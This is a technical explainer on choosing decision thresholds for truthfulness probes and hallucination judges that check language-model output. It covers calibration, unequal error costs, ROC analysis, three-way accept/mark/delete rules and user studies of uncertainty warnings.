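# Setting the decision threshold of a truthfulness classifier when its scores are poorly calibrated and its errors have unequal costs

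## What a truthfulness classifier outputs and what the threshold decides

A truthfulness classifier is a model that takes in a statement and returns a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the statement is to be true. Developers use these classifiers mainly to check large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which sometimes write fluent falsehoods. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system accepts a statement as true. The usual default is 0.5.

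### From a statement to a score

Some classifiers take the text of the statement as input, and others use what a language model computes as it processes that text. A language model passes each token (a word or a piece of one) through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, its hidden activations, which the next layer takes as input. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input.

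Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, built a probe called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). They ran statements through two open language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, each with 32 layers of 4,096 units, and recorded the activations at one chosen layer. Their paper does not specify which token the activations came from. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), who replicated the work in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found from the original code that it was the last token.

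Those 4,096 numbers go into a plain feedforward network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. That makes about 1.1 million weights, tiny next to the language model's billions. The network reduces its input to a single number $z$, which can be anything from very negative to very positive, and a sigmoid function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

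The result $s$ is the score. A $z$ of zero gives exactly 0.5.

For training, Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled sentence templates from tables. One true statement is "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in a value from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT generated the scientific facts and their opposites. Two people checked these, and 48 were removed because at least one checker had doubts. Training adjusts the network's weights so that true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0.

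The test is stricter than usual because the probe is trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it cannot rely on having learned what true sentences about the tested topic look like. With about half of the statements true, average accuracy over the six topics was 71% for the best layer of OPT-6.7b and 83% for the best layer of Llama 2-7b. Servedio and colleagues trained 20 new probes per layer and got nearly the same averages. However, they objected that random swaps produce falsehoods such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model would be unlikely to write by itself, so good results on them may not carry over to the errors that language models actually make.

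Later probes are often even simpler. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses logistic regression, which applies the same sigmoid to a single weighted sum of the activations.

Judge models, which assess the text itself, need a threshold just as much as probes do. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five "decision models", which pick a verdict from a fixed list and return a probability for each option without writing any prose. Unlike a truthfulness score, the probability they use is the chance that a response contains a hallucination, and they count the response as hallucinated when that chance exceeds 0.5. A developer who wanted to accept only responses with at least a 0.9 chance of being free of hallucinations would have to flag every response with a hallucination probability above 0.1. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*,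 Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used one such model, the commercial product Jev, and set a threshold on its confidence in either verdict. They accepted the confident verdicts and sent the remaining items to a more expensive judge.

### Four outcomes, two of them errors

Flagging a statement means not accepting it. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the language model could then either mark the sentence as doubtful for the user or delete it and write another. Each statement is either true or false, and is either accepted or flagged, so there are four possible outcomes.

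| | Score at or above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | correct acceptance | false flag |
| False statement | false acceptance | correct flag |

Raising the threshold can only turn acceptances into flags, so false acceptances can't increase and false flags can't decrease. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error unless the classifier also improves.

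Accuracy, the share of statements classified correctly, counts both kinds of error together, so it doesn't show how many of each there were. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, on the same 495 claims. The models judged whether supplied documents supported each claim, which is a narrower question than whether the claim is true, but the errors have the same structure. On the benchmark's standard measure, balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, a difference well within the noise. Yet Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims as supported and Astra 14.1%, a statistically significant difference. The published rates correspond to the following counts.

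| | False acceptances (of 198 unsupported claims) | False flags (of 297 supported claims) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 46 | 54 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 79 | 107 |

Jev made slightly fewer errors in total than Astra. Someone who mainly wants to keep unsupported claims out would still pick Astra or raise Jev's threshold. Astra's threshold couldn't be adjusted here because its interface returned a verdict without a probability.

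The plain count also depends on the base rate, the share of statements being judged that are true. It was 60% in this sample, which favours a judge that labels statements "supported" more readily. If most of the claims had been false, the same two judges, judging the same way, would have ranked in the opposite order.

### Ranking, cutting and calibration

A classifier can rank statements well and still make poor decisions because its threshold is badly set. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

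Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give an extreme example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions did. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. The margin by which it favored YES over NO was always above zero, but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. Raising the threshold from zero to about 2.93 increased accuracy to 81% on types of argument that were not used to choose the new threshold. If the margins are converted to scores with the sigmoid above, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.95.

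The task was artificial logic, and the model was very small. A 4-billion-parameter model from the same family gained almost nothing from the same correction because its margins already fell on both sides of zero. A bad threshold is therefore not inevitable in language models, but it has to be checked for separately, since AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. *HalluTracer* (2026), a probe that averages evidence over many layers before the language model starts its answer, had the highest AUC among the compared methods in 23 of 24 test conditions. A developer who adopts it because of that result still has to set a threshold.

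Setting a threshold requires a validation split, which is a set of labelled statements not used to train or test the classifier. Tuning the threshold on the test statements will overstate the classifier's performance, because the threshold will partly fit chance patterns in that sample.

Scores are calibrated when a fraction $p$ of the statements scored $p$ are true, so about 90 of every 100 statements scored 0.9 are true. The calibration curve plots the fraction of statements that are true at each raw score. For calibrated scores, it is the diagonal.

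### Seventeen statements and two thresholds

Azaria and Mitchell report SAPLMA's scores for 17 statements outside the training data, ten true and seven false, using the 28th layer of OPT-6.7b. (They give the count as 14, but their table has 17 rows.) Here are the scores from highest to lowest, with the decision at the default threshold of 0.5 and at 0.8838, the average threshold from tuning on sentences the language model had written, using the same layer.

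| Statement | Label | Score | At 0.5 | At 0.8838 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Aniston is an actress | true | 0.9985 | accept | accept |
| Kevin Durant is a basketball player | true | 0.9883 | accept | accept |
| The sun is hot, and it radiates its heat to Earth | true | 0.9620 | accept | accept |
| Harry Potter is fictional | true | 0.9256 | accept | accept |
| H2O is water, which is essential for humans | true | 0.9032 | accept | accept |
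| Harry Potter is an imaginary figure | true | 0.8354 | accept | flag |
| Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player (misspelt on purpose) | true | 0.7105 | accept | flag |
| Jennifer Aniston is a female person | true | 0.6433 | accept | flag |
| The world is round and rotates | true | 0.6191 | accept | flag |
| The sun protects Earth from heat | false | 0.3751 | flag | flag |
| Jennifer Aniston is not an actress | false | 0.0831 | flag | flag |
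| Kevin Durant is a basketeer | true | 0.0469 | flag | flag |
| The Earth is flat | false | 0.0342 | flag | flag |
| Humans don't need water | false | 0.0282 | flag | flag |
| The Earth is flat like a pancake | false | 0.0097 | flag | flag |
| Harry Potter is real | false | 0.0016 | flag | flag |
| Kevin Durant is a baseball player | false | 0.0001 | flag | flag |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe accepts nine of the ten true statements and none of the seven false ones, so it classifies 16 of 17 correctly (94%). Its one error is rejecting a true statement about "basketeer", a rare word for a basketball player. At 0.8838, it accepts only five true statements, and accuracy drops to 71%. The higher threshold has no benefit here, because the probe already accepted no false statements at 0.5.

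The AUC is the same in both cases because the scores are unchanged. Ten true and seven false statements make 70 pairs, and the true statement scores higher in 68 of them, so the AUC is 0.97. Both exceptions involve "basketeer".

Seventeen hand-picked sentences are not enough to establish how good the probe is, but they do show that the right threshold for SAPLMA depends on the statements being judged as well as on the classifier. No false statement here scores above 0.38, and all but one of the true ones score above 0.61, so any threshold between those two scores works equally well. On sentences that OPT-6.7b generated, plausible falsehoods often scored above 0.5, and the higher threshold of 0.8838 helped.

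### Two reasons to leave 0.5

The default threshold of 0.5 is justified if the scores are calibrated and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When a statement has a calibrated score of $p$, accepting it is a mistake with probability $1 - p$, and flagging it is a mistake with probability $p$. Accepting statements whenever $p$ is at least 0.5 therefore gives the fewest expected mistakes.

The score may not be a real probability. A sigmoid output lies between 0 and 1 whatever the network has learned, and scores can rank statements well without being calibrated. Halving every score in the table above would leave the order and the AUC of 0.97 unchanged, but the highest score would be just under 0.5 and the default threshold would flag all seventeen statements. Real distortions are less uniform than this. Do Rosario and Atef found that the documents supported 29% of the claims to which Jev gave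 a probability of about 0.05.

The two mistakes may also differ in cost. Do Rosario and Atef describe a false flag on a supported claim as leading to a retry, a second opinion or a hedge shown to the user, while a false acceptance sends out a hallucination marked as approved. The cost ratio is the cost of one false acceptance divided by the cost of one false flag. When it differs from 1, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is generally not the one with the lowest total cost, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. Recalibrating the scores is therefore not enough to set the threshold, and neither is agreeing on the costs while the scores remain distorted.

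## How unequal costs fix the threshold when the scores are real probabilities

Suppose for now that the scores are calibrated. The right threshold then depends only on what the two errors cost.

### From two costs to one threshold

Let $c_A$ be the cost of a false acceptance and $c_R$ the cost of a false flag, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Take a statement that is true with probability $p$. Accepting it is a mistake only if it is false, so the expected cost of accepting is $(1-p)\,c_A$. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is true, so the expected cost of flagging is $p\,c_R$. Accepting is at least as cheap as flagging when

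$$(1-p)\,c_A \le p\,c_R$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $c_A \le p\,(c_A + c_R)$, so the system should accept when

$$p \ge t^* = \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_R} = \frac{r}{r+1}$$

where $r = c_A / c_R$ is the cost ratio. Doubling both costs doubles the bill but changes no decision.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Highest chance of falsehood at which to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 in 5 |
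| 9 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |

The standard machine learning reference for this rule is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan stresses that it can be best to act as if one thing were true when the opposite is more likely. A bank, for example, may reasonably decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Likewise, with a cost ratio of 9, accepting a statement that has an 85% chance of being true costs 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 on average, while flagging it costs 0.85, so the system should flag it even though it is probably true.

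Some classifiers instead score the bad event, as the decision models do when they return the probability of a hallucination. The rule is then to flag when that probability exceeds $1/(r+1)$. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on sorting security alerts, sets the cost of a missed attack at ten times that of a false alarm, and so escalates any alert with at least a 1/11 (0.0909) chance of being an attack. The system can therefore ignore an alert only when the chance that it is harmless is above about 91%.

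Developers could also build the costs into the training data. Elkan proves that, in principle, multiplying the number of false training examples by $t^*/(1-t^*)$, which is the cost ratio, makes a classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.5 behave as if its threshold were $t^*$. But he argues that this rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree classifiers, and he recommends training on the data as they are and putting the costs into the threshold. This also avoids retraining when the costs change. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) points out this advantage for models that are expensive to retrain or that developers can access only through an interface.

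### When correct decisions also have a value

So far, correct decisions have cost nothing. In general, all four outcomes can have a value, positive or negative. Write $a_T$ and $a_F$ for the value of accepting a true and a false statement, and $f_T$ and $f_F$ for the value of flagging them. The threshold becomes

$$t^* = \frac{f_F - a_F}{(f_F - a_F) + (a_T - f_T)}$$

This is Elkan's general rule as Perez-Lebel and colleagues state it. The cost of a false acceptance is now how much worse it is to accept a false statement than to flag it, and the cost of a false flag is how much worse it is to flag a true statement than to accept it.

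For example, suppose an accepted true statement is worth 1, an accepted false one −9, and a deleted statement 0. The threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Now suppose that the language model has to write a replacement for every deleted statement, which lowers the value of each deletion by 1. Deleting a statement is then worth −1 whether it is true or false, so the threshold drops to 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, even though accepting a false statement does as much harm as before.

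Elkan also requires the wrong decision to be worse than the right one, whether the statement is true or false. If flagging a false statement were no better than accepting it, the best policy would be to accept every statement regardless of its score.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs and benefits from different baselines. His example is a dataset of German loan applications that came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. He objects that a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is, so both refusals should have the same cost. The error doesn't affect the threshold here, which is a 5/6 chance of repayment either way, but it distorts comparisons between groups of customers. If refusals count as 0 and a repaid loan as a gain of 1, a bank with one customer for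 each combination of decision and outcome loses 4, and a bank with four borrowers who all repay gains 4. The difference is 8, but the dataset's costs give 6.

Counting the same benefit twice is a worse mistake, because it does move the threshold. In the example without replacement costs, someone might assign +1 to an accepted true statement and also −1 to a deleted one for the lost benefit. The threshold would then be 9/(9 + 2), or about 0.82, instead of 0.9.

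The values can also differ from case to case. Elkan illustrates this with card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Under the formula, the bank should approve a $10 payment if it has at least a 60% chance of being legitimate, but should require 85% for $100 and 96% for $1,000. A chatbot's statements about drug doses and about film release dates could need different thresholds for the same reason. *Removable Defects* (2026), which analyses when an AI system should act or escalate, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and considers a system badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold as the stakes rise.

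### The same rule on the ROC curve

Many evaluations show a classifier's performance as an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under this curve is the AUC. The curve plots the share of true statements accepted, $y$, against the share of false statements accepted, $x$, at each threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the classifier up and to the right along the curve.

With base rate $\pi$, the expected cost per statement at a point on the curve is

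$$\pi\,(1-y)\,c_R + (1-\pi)\,x\,c_A$$

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use this expression to draw lines through points of equal cost. Moving along such a line, the extra false acceptances exactly offset the false flags avoided, so its slope is

$$m = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{c_A}{c_R}$$

The slope $m$ is the odds of false to true statements times the cost ratio. Lines nearer the top left have lower costs, so the best threshold is at the point where the lowest-cost line that reaches the curve touches it. If the curve is smooth, its slope at that point is also $m$. With equal numbers of true and false statements and a cost ratio of 9, $m$ is 9, and the best point is usually near the left edge, where the classifier accepts few falsehoods.

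The base rate appears in this formula but not in $r/(r+1)$, because a calibrated probability already includes it. The axes of the ROC curve don't, since each is a share of only the true or only the false statements. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot L$$

Here $L$ is how many times as common a given score is among true statements as among false ones, which is also the slope of the ROC curve at that score. The probability rule requires $p/(1-p)$ to be at least $r$. Substituting $L\pi/(1-\pi)$ for $p/(1-p)$ and rearranging gives the slope condition, $L \ge r(1-\pi)/\pi$.

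Suppose a score is nine times as common among true statements as among false ones. If half of all statements are true, a statement with that score has a 90% chance of being true, and it just passes at a cost ratio of 9. If only a fifth are true, the odds that it is true fall to 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, a probability of 69%, so the system should flag it. The probability threshold is 0.9 in both cases, but the required slope on the ROC curve rises from 9 to 36.

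### Two judges with the same balanced accuracy

The costs of errors can reverse a choice between two classifiers that look equally good on average. Liu and colleagues tested their judges on 2,675 responses that language models had written from supplied documents. Human annotators had rated 1,732 of these sound and 943 faulty, meaning that at least some of the content conflicted with the documents or had no support in them. Perplexity's decision model, pplx, and OpenAI's general language model gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%, and Jev had 82.5%.

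Their errors were very different. The table converts the published error rates into approximate counts and gives total costs as multiples of the cost of one false flag.

| Judge | False acceptances (of 943) | False flags (of 1,732) | Total cost at ratio 1 | Total cost at ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 297 (31.5%) | 55 (3.2%) | 352 | 1,540 |
| gpt-6-sol | 56 (5.9%) | 499 (28.8%) | 555 | 779 |
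| Jev | 194 (20.6%) | 249 (14.4%) | 443 | 1,219 |

If both errors cost the same, pplx is clearly the best choice. If a false acceptance costs five times as much as a false flag, the total cost of pplx's errors is about twice that of gpt-6-sol's. The totals are equal when $297r + 55 = 56r + 499$, where $r$ is the cost of a false acceptance divided by the cost of a false flag, so $r$ is about 1.84.

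That ratio is also the number of sound responses divided by the number of faulty ones, 1,732/943, because balanced accuracy weights the two groups equally and so counts each error in the smaller group for more. Ranking judges by balanced accuracy on this sample therefore amounts to assuming that a false acceptance is 1.84 times as bad as a false flag. A sample with a different proportion of faulty responses would imply a different ratio.

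Expected cost is the average cost per decision, and calculating it requires stating how much each kind of error costs. At a cost ratio of 5, it is 0.58 for pplx and 0.29 for gpt-6-sol. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that the ordinary and balanced error rates are special cases of expected cost, each with particular costs built in. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification tasks, with costs chosen to fit the task.

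Jev never has the lowest cost of the three, though it comes within about four units of the lowest at the break-even ratio. On the ROC graph, its point lies just below the line between the other two. Provost and Fawcett show that a classifier can be optimal only if it lies on the convex hull, the outer boundary that such lines form. A gap this small could easily be due to chance, so it isn't a good reason to rule Jev out.

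At a high enough cost ratio, flagging every response costs less than using any of the three judges as it stands. Flagging everything costs 1,732 whatever the ratio, which is less than the cost of gpt-6-sol's errors when the ratio is above about 22. These figures are for judges that use a hallucination probability of 0.5 as their threshold. At a ratio of 5, the threshold would instead be 1/6, which would catch some of the faulty responses that pplx accepted but also produce more false flags. How well that works depends on how well calibrated pplx's probabilities are.

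The price of running the judges matters much less. The whole test cost about $0.09 with pplx and $10.97 with gpt-6-sol. At a ratio of 5, gpt-6-sol's errors cost 761 units less, so it is worth the extra $10.88 if a false flag, which counts as one unit, costs more than about 1.4 cents.

A developer can't assume that a judge will make the same kind of error on another task. Jev missed 49% of the self-contradictory documents in one dataset and 81% of the contradictory reasoning chains in another. When checking whether responses followed instructions, however, it wrongly flagged 56% of those that did. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate for each type of hallucination.

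### Where a cost ratio comes from

Perez-Lebel and colleagues leave the cost values to an expert and note that defining them is a task in itself. In some settings the costs are partly in money, such as the price of a second check or a refund. For most statements they aren't, so someone has to judge them. It helps to ask that person how many true statements they would be willing to lose to stop one false one. Someone who would give up nine but no more has a cost ratio of 9. The same question is useful for checking an existing threshold. If SAPLMA's scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.8838 would suit someone willing to lose about 7.6 true statements for each false one stopped.

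A single cost ratio treats all false acceptances as equally bad, but the faulty responses a classifier accepts may not be typical of faulty responses in general. In the test above, pplx caught 96% of the responses with three or more faulty passages but only 57% of those with one. If a single unsupported detail does less harm than several, the average response pplx missed is less harmful than the average faulty response, and the ratio should be based on the harm of the missed responses.

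People who use the same classifier may also disagree about the costs of its errors. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) deals with language models that write code calling for software packages that don't exist. Attackers can register the invented names and fill the packages with malicious code. Most detectors either flag a package or let it pass. Hillah and colleagues argue that a detector should output a probability and let each user set the threshold, because each has to weigh the nuisance of false alarms against the danger of a missed package. Their detector gave about 0.30 to two real but suspicious-looking packages, a score meant to prompt human review. If the only options were to block a package or let it through, a team should block at 0.30 if it thinks a miss is at least 2.3 times as bad as a false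 alarm.

### Reporting results without an agreed ratio

A rough range for the cost ratio is often enough. Anyone who is sure that a false acceptance is at least twice but less than twenty times as bad as a false flag can choose gpt-6-sol over pplx in the test above. Published results should therefore include at least both error rates and the numbers of true and false statements, so that readers can calculate the total for their own costs.

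An evaluation can also plot expected cost over a range of cost ratios, and Drummond and Holte (2006) developed cost curves for this purpose. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), for example, plots thresholds for ratios from 1 to 50, because wrongly marking a good edit as vandalism seemed worse than missing a bad one, but it was unclear how much worse. The plot also shows when the classifier stops being useful. At ratios above 30, the threshold with the lowest cost on the data was 1, and the classifier no longer told good edits from bad ones.

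If a single number is needed, the expected cost can be averaged over many ratios. The Brier score, a common measure of how good probabilities are, does this implicitly. It is the average squared difference between the score and the truth, with true statements counted as 1 and false ones as 0. To see the connection, scale the two costs so that they add up to 1. The cost of a false acceptance is then equal to the threshold $t$, and the cost of a false flag is $1-t$. A false statement with score $s$ is accepted at every threshold up to $s$, and a true one is flagged at every threshold above $s$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, their costs are

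$$\int_0^s t\,dt = \frac{s^2}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_s^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-s)^2}{2}$$

Each is half of the squared difference, so the Brier score is twice the average cost.

This average puts half its weight on thresholds below 0.5, where a false flag is worse than a false acceptance. Few people who check chatbots for falsehoods would rank the errors that way. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* replaces the even weighting with distributions that describe what someone believes about the costs, and trains the classifier on the resulting average cost. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, keep the Brier score but restrict it to a plausible range of thresholds. They also reviewed papers from three major conferences and found that most relied on a fixed threshold or on the top-ranked cases alone.

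If a developer puts the cost ratio between 4 and 19, the relevant thresholds run from 0.8 to 0.95. A false statement scored 0.6 adds 0.36 to the sum of squared errors that the ordinary Brier score averages, but it leads to no error for this developer, because its score is below every threshold in that range and the statement would be flagged.

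## Whether it is better to mark a true statement as unsure than to let a false one through

Azaria and Mitchell argue, in one sentence, that spreading false information is worse than deleting a true sentence or marking it as unsure, which is a reason to put the cost ratio above 1. They offer this as a second justification for thresholds between 0.81 and 0.91, at which SAPLMA classified model-written sentences more accurately than at 0.5. The argument doesn't seem to have influenced the thresholds themselves, since they call them optimal and report only accuracy for them, which counts both errors equally. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore set the threshold at least as high as they did.

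For the argument to hold, readers must believe the statements that the system accepts, because a falsehood that nobody believes does little harm. They must also heed marks, because otherwise marking a falsehood prevents no harm. Finally, a mark on a true statement must inconvenience them little, perhaps by taking a few seconds of their time to look the claim up. Azaria and Mitchell planned an experiment in which some people would use an unfiltered language model and others one that SAPLMA checked. They hoped to show that people would trust the checked system and understand its limits better, but the paper reports no such results.

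They also treat deleting and marking as interchangeable in that sentence. But a reader can still use or check a true statement that has been marked, which isn't possible once it has been deleted. They separate the two in their limitations section. If the system isn't confident either way, it marks the statement so that the reader treats it with caution. If it classifies the statement as false, the language model deletes it, lowers the probability of the deleted words to avoid repeating the sentence, and writes another.

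### Accepting, marking and deleting

That proposal needs two thresholds. Let $A$ be the cost of accepting a false statement, $D$ the cost of deleting a true one, and $m$ the cost of marking any statement, true or false. Accepting a true statement and deleting a false one cost nothing. For a statement with a calibrated probability $p$ of being true, the expected costs are

$$\text{accept: } (1-p)A \qquad \text{mark: } m \qquad \text{delete: } pD$$

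Accepting is at least as cheap as marking when $(1-p)A \le m$, and deleting is at least as cheap as marking when $pD \le m$. The system should therefore

$$\text{accept if } p \ge 1 - \frac{m}{A}, \qquad \text{delete if } p \le \frac{m}{D}, \qquad \text{and mark in between.}$$

Researchers in pattern recognition call the middle choice a reject option, and C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of it is the classic one. There is room for a middle choice only if $m/D$ is less than $1 - m/A$, which rearranges to

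$$m < \frac{AD}{A+D}$$

The right-hand side is the expected cost at the threshold that the system would use if it could only accept or delete. The lower of the expected costs of those two choices is highest at that threshold, so if marking a statement as unsure doesn't reduce the expected cost there, it won't at any other probability.

Suppose that accepting a falsehood costs 10, deleting a truth costs 2, and marking a statement as unsure costs 0.5. The system should accept statements with at least a 95% chance of being true, delete those with at most a 25% chance, and mark the rest. Marking remains useful for some statements as long as it costs less than 20/12, or about 1.67.

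| Chance of being true | Cost of accepting | Cost of marking | Cost of deleting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.94 | accept |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 | mark |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | mark |
| 0.20 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | delete |

Without the option to mark a statement as unsure, the same costs give a single threshold of 10/12, or about 0.83. Adding the option raises the threshold for accepting a statement to 0.95 and lowers the threshold for deleting one to 0.25. The system marks statements whose chance of being true is between the two. It would otherwise have accepted those above 0.83 and deleted those below.

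The lower the penalty for marking a statement as unsure, the wider the middle range in which the system does so. At a penalty of 0.1, it would mark every statement with between a 5% and a 99% chance of being true. With no penalty, it would mark everything that wasn't certain. Chatbots already do something similar with their standing notice that they can make mistakes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) observes that users often accept wrong answers uncritically despite these notices. Readers can't use a notice that applies to every statement to decide which ones to check. The rule doesn't account for this because it gives each mark the same penalty, however many others are on the page.

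### When most statements are true

The asymmetry argument compares one true statement marked as unsure with one accepted false statement, but changing the threshold rarely trades them one for one. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 statements, 950 of them true, and a stricter threshold lowers the share of true statements accepted from 95% to 70% and the share of false ones accepted from 50% to 15%. The table gives the expected counts and the total costs based on the values above.

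| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True statements flagged (of 950) | 47.5 | 285 |
| False statements accepted (of 50) | 25 | 7.5 |
| Share of flagged statements that are false | 34% | 13% |
| Share of accepted statements that are false | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Total cost if flagging means marking | 286 | 239 |
| Total cost if flagging means deleting | 345 | 645 |

The stricter threshold flags 237.5 more true statements and stops 17.5 more falsehoods, a ratio of about 13.6 to one. It is worthwhile only if stopping a falsehood prevents more than 13.6 times the harm that flagging a true statement does. In the example, that depends on what the system does with flagged statements. If it marks them, stopping a falsehood prevents a net harm of 9.5 (10 minus 0.5 for the mark) and marking a true statement does a harm of 0.5, a ratio of 19. If it deletes them, the harms are 10 and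 2, a ratio of only 5. The stricter threshold is therefore right for marking but much too strict for deleting. This difference matters because Azaria and Mitchell's sentence covers both.

This result depends on the base rate. If only half of the 1,000 statements were true, the same change of threshold would flag 125 more true statements and stop 175 more falsehoods. Even someone who minded both errors equally would then prefer the change, because accuracy would rise from 72.5% to 77.5%. With 950 true statements, the change lowers accuracy from about 93% to 71%. Azaria and Mitchell tuned and tested their thresholds on sentences of which 48.6% were true. A strict threshold can look like an improvement on such a set and still flag far too much of the output of a language model that is usually right.

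### What readers do with marks

The three-way rule assumes that a mark removes all the harm of a false statement. In practice, some readers will overlook the mark or believe the statement anyway. If a share $h$ of the harm remains, the expected cost of marking is $m + (1-p)hA$. For $h$ below 1, the system should then

$$\text{accept if } p \ge 1 - \frac{m}{(1-h)A} \qquad \text{and delete if } p \le \frac{m + hA}{D + hA}$$

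With the example costs, if half of the harm from a false statement remains after it is marked, the range in which marking is best shrinks from 0.25–0.95 to 0.79–0.90. If 70% or more of the harm remains, marking is never the best choice, and the system should go back to the single threshold of 0.83. Whether marks are worth using depends on how readers respond to them.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to a very strict classifier. In the study, 2,159 Americans saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, while others also saw ChatGPT 3.5's answer on whether each was likely to be true. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines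 false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true ones, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. It therefore accepted no false headlines but flagged 17 of the 20 true ones as false or unsure.

ChatGPT's answers did not help readers tell true headlines from false ones, though they should have helped a great deal if false acceptances were all that mattered. DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. It was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who had to see ChatGPT's answers than among those who saw only headlines, a difference that could be due to chance. Belief changed significantly in two of the five combinations of truth and verdict that occurred, both times for the worse. Belief fell by 12.75 points for true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, and rose by 9.12 points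 for false headlines about which it was unsure.

The rise counts against marking doubtful statements, because it means that $h$ was above 1 and the mark did more harm than no mark would have. But it rests on two headlines, and the margin of error runs from 1.7 to 16.4 points. ChatGPT's unsure answers also often began by saying that the event was possible, which a reader could take as encouragement. DeVerna and colleagues point out that their result conflicts with earlier research in which people read uncertain fact-checks as a sign that a claim was false. The drop in belief in mislabelled true headlines rests on four headlines but is much less likely to be due to chance, and it shows that a wrong verdict of "false" does harm. DeVerna and colleagues report no significant change in belief for the 13 true headlines that got an unsure answer, so an unsure verdict may reduce belief in a true statement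 less than a verdict of "false" does.

Fact-checks written by people worked much better. They raised discernment by about 18 points, mostly because belief in true headlines rose by almost 16 points, while belief in false ones hardly changed. In each check, the writer stated whether the headline was true or false and commented on the publisher's reputation. The comparison is imperfect because DeVerna and colleagues recruited this group in 2024 and the others in 2023. Still, readers seem to have benefited mainly from learning which headlines they could believe, and a system that only adds warnings doesn't give them that information.

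Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from a language model, four correct and four incorrect. One group saw the answers alone. The other groups also saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words, which was darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

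The shading increased agreement with the answers. The other two formats didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each reasoning step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the provided links, apparently relying on the scores instead. No format reliably improved accuracy. Good marks could still be useful, because these scores came from ordinary methods that often assign high confidence to wrong answers. The formats also differed in their graphics and how they estimated uncertainty, so the differences between groups may not be due to the level of detail alone.

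Readers respond to marks of uncertainty, though not always in the way the designer wants, and the wording can matter as well. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. They also cite work by Metzger and colleagues in which written disclaimers about a language model's limits reduced excessive trust. The research that *U-Lens* (2026) reviews also links worded uncertainty to changes in trust, reliance and task performance.

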